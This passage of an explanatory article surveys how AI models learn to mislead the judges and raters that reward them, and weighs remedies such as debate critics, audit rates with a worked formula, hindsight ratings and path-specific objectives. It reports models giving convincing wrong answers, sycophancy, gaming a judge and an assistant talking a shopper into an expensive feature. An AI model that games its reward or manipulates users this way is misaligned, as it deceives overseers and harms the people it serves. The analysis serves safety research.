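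A reward for leading the judge to the right verdict would fit the indifference account better. Kenton and colleagues tried this using gold labels. The critic improved only slowly, even though the same kind of model learned to classify solutions quite well in a separate test. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway, or its decisions too noisy, for the critic to learn from.

They also tried two simpler changes to the reward. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one, as RLHF usually does with raters, led to faster hacking. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and sped up its decline. The critic therefore seems to have helped in a way that a tidier presentation could not.

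An older experiment with reading questions supports the idea that it helps to have advisers argue against each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that an AI judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with less trained ones. Training a single adviser to be more persuasive brought no such improvement. Two advisers who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments helped almost as much as a debate, so hearing both sides may matter more than rebuttal.

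The DeepMind result is good evidence that a critic can make an AI judge harder to game in mathematics, where every answer is right or wrong. The researchers expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones in less clear-cut subjects. They also didn't show the solutions to people. About a quarter of the solver's final answers were still wrong, and those answers could be more convincing than an ordinary model's wrong answers because they had got past a critic.

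### How often must a developer audit?

A more direct way to make the reward depend on correctness is to check some training answers against gold labels and penalise the wrong ones. We can roughly estimate how many checks this takes with a simple calculation.

Suppose the model doesn't know the answer to a question. It can give a convincing wrong answer or admit that it doesn't know. Approval is worth 1 point, and raters approve the wrong answer with probability f. The admission earns a points. The developer audits a random share q of answers, and a wrong answer loses c points when audited, instead of earning anything for approval. On average, the wrong answer therefore earns:

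(1 − q) × f − q × c

Misleading the rater doesn't pay when this is less than a, which means:

q > (f − a) / (f + c)

If a = 0.3 and c = 1, the developer has to audit about 8% of answers when f is 0.41, roughly the false positive rate before training in Wen and colleagues' reading task. When f is 0.65, the rate after training, the developer has to audit about 21%. An audit rate that is high enough at the start can therefore become too low as the model gets more convincing, so the developer has to keep measuring f.

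The calculation is illustrative and makes the generous assumptions that the auditor never makes a mistake, the model can't predict which answers the auditor will check, and an admission gets the same reward whether or not anyone audits it. The model also has to produce both kinds of answer often enough for training to compare them, so a model that never says "I don't know" can't learn that saying it brings a higher reward.

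The formula also assumes that an attempted answer is certain to be wrong. In the reading task, a model could guess between two options and be right half the time. Suppose raters approve 70% of right answers, and an audited right answer earns the full point. With the same values of a and c, the developer would have to audit about 46% of answers when f is 0.41 and 56% when it is 0.65. Raising the penalty to 3 points would lower these figures to about 16% and 22%. But a heavy penalty makes the reward noisier, because the reward then depends heavily on which answers the developer happens to check. It also discourages the model from answering when it is only probably right.

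The amount of checking required depends on the task. One gold label for a multiple-choice question can be used to check every answer the model gives, while each new essay needs its own check. The auditor should also check the evidence, because checking only the final answer would reward a correct answer supported by invented statistics.

### Conflicts, and tasks without gold labels

Some of these remedies work against each other. Kirchner and colleagues' first experiment shows that rewarding correctness alone, as the indifference account might suggest, can produce answers that people struggle to check, which is bad on the bypassing account. Conversely, the word limit in the debate experiment stops the critic from exploiting the judge's weakness for long critiques, but 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

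Hindsight ratings can conflict with path-specific objectives. An assistant might talk a shopper into wanting an expensive feature, sell them a product that has it, and a month later receive an excellent rating that is sincere and well informed. A path-specific objective that treated the shopper's wishes as delicate would not count that rating, because it would evaluate the purchase against what the shopper wanted before the conversation.

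A developer's choice will often depend on whether gold labels are available.

| Remedy | What it needs during training | Without gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | A prediction of how the rater would have responded after a default action | Possible, but untested on raters |
| Prover-verifier training | The right answer to every problem | Fails |
| Fuller input for the reward model | The source material | Works if the reward model can find the answer in it |
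| Hindsight ratings | Outcomes that the user can see or a model can simulate | Works if the outcomes reveal the error |
| Agreement penalty | Knowledge of which users are wrong | Fails, or penalises deserved agreement |
| Debate | A judge that the critic can't easily game | Possible, but the main test was on maths |
| Audits | The right answers for a random sample | Fails |

A developer with gold labels for only some tasks could train on those and hope that good behavior carries over to the rest. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this but trained on only one set of problems. Liang and colleagues found some evidence for it. After training with hindsight on shopping alone, their assistant scored 0.50 on a set of hallucination tests, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after ordinary training. The hindsight-trained assistant improved much less on sycophancy.

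Bad habits can carry over too, perhaps more easily. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on fewer problems, the model rewarded for right answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while the model rewarded by the judge lost much less of its reward. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few tasks on which misleading answers earn reward could teach a model habits it uses on many others.
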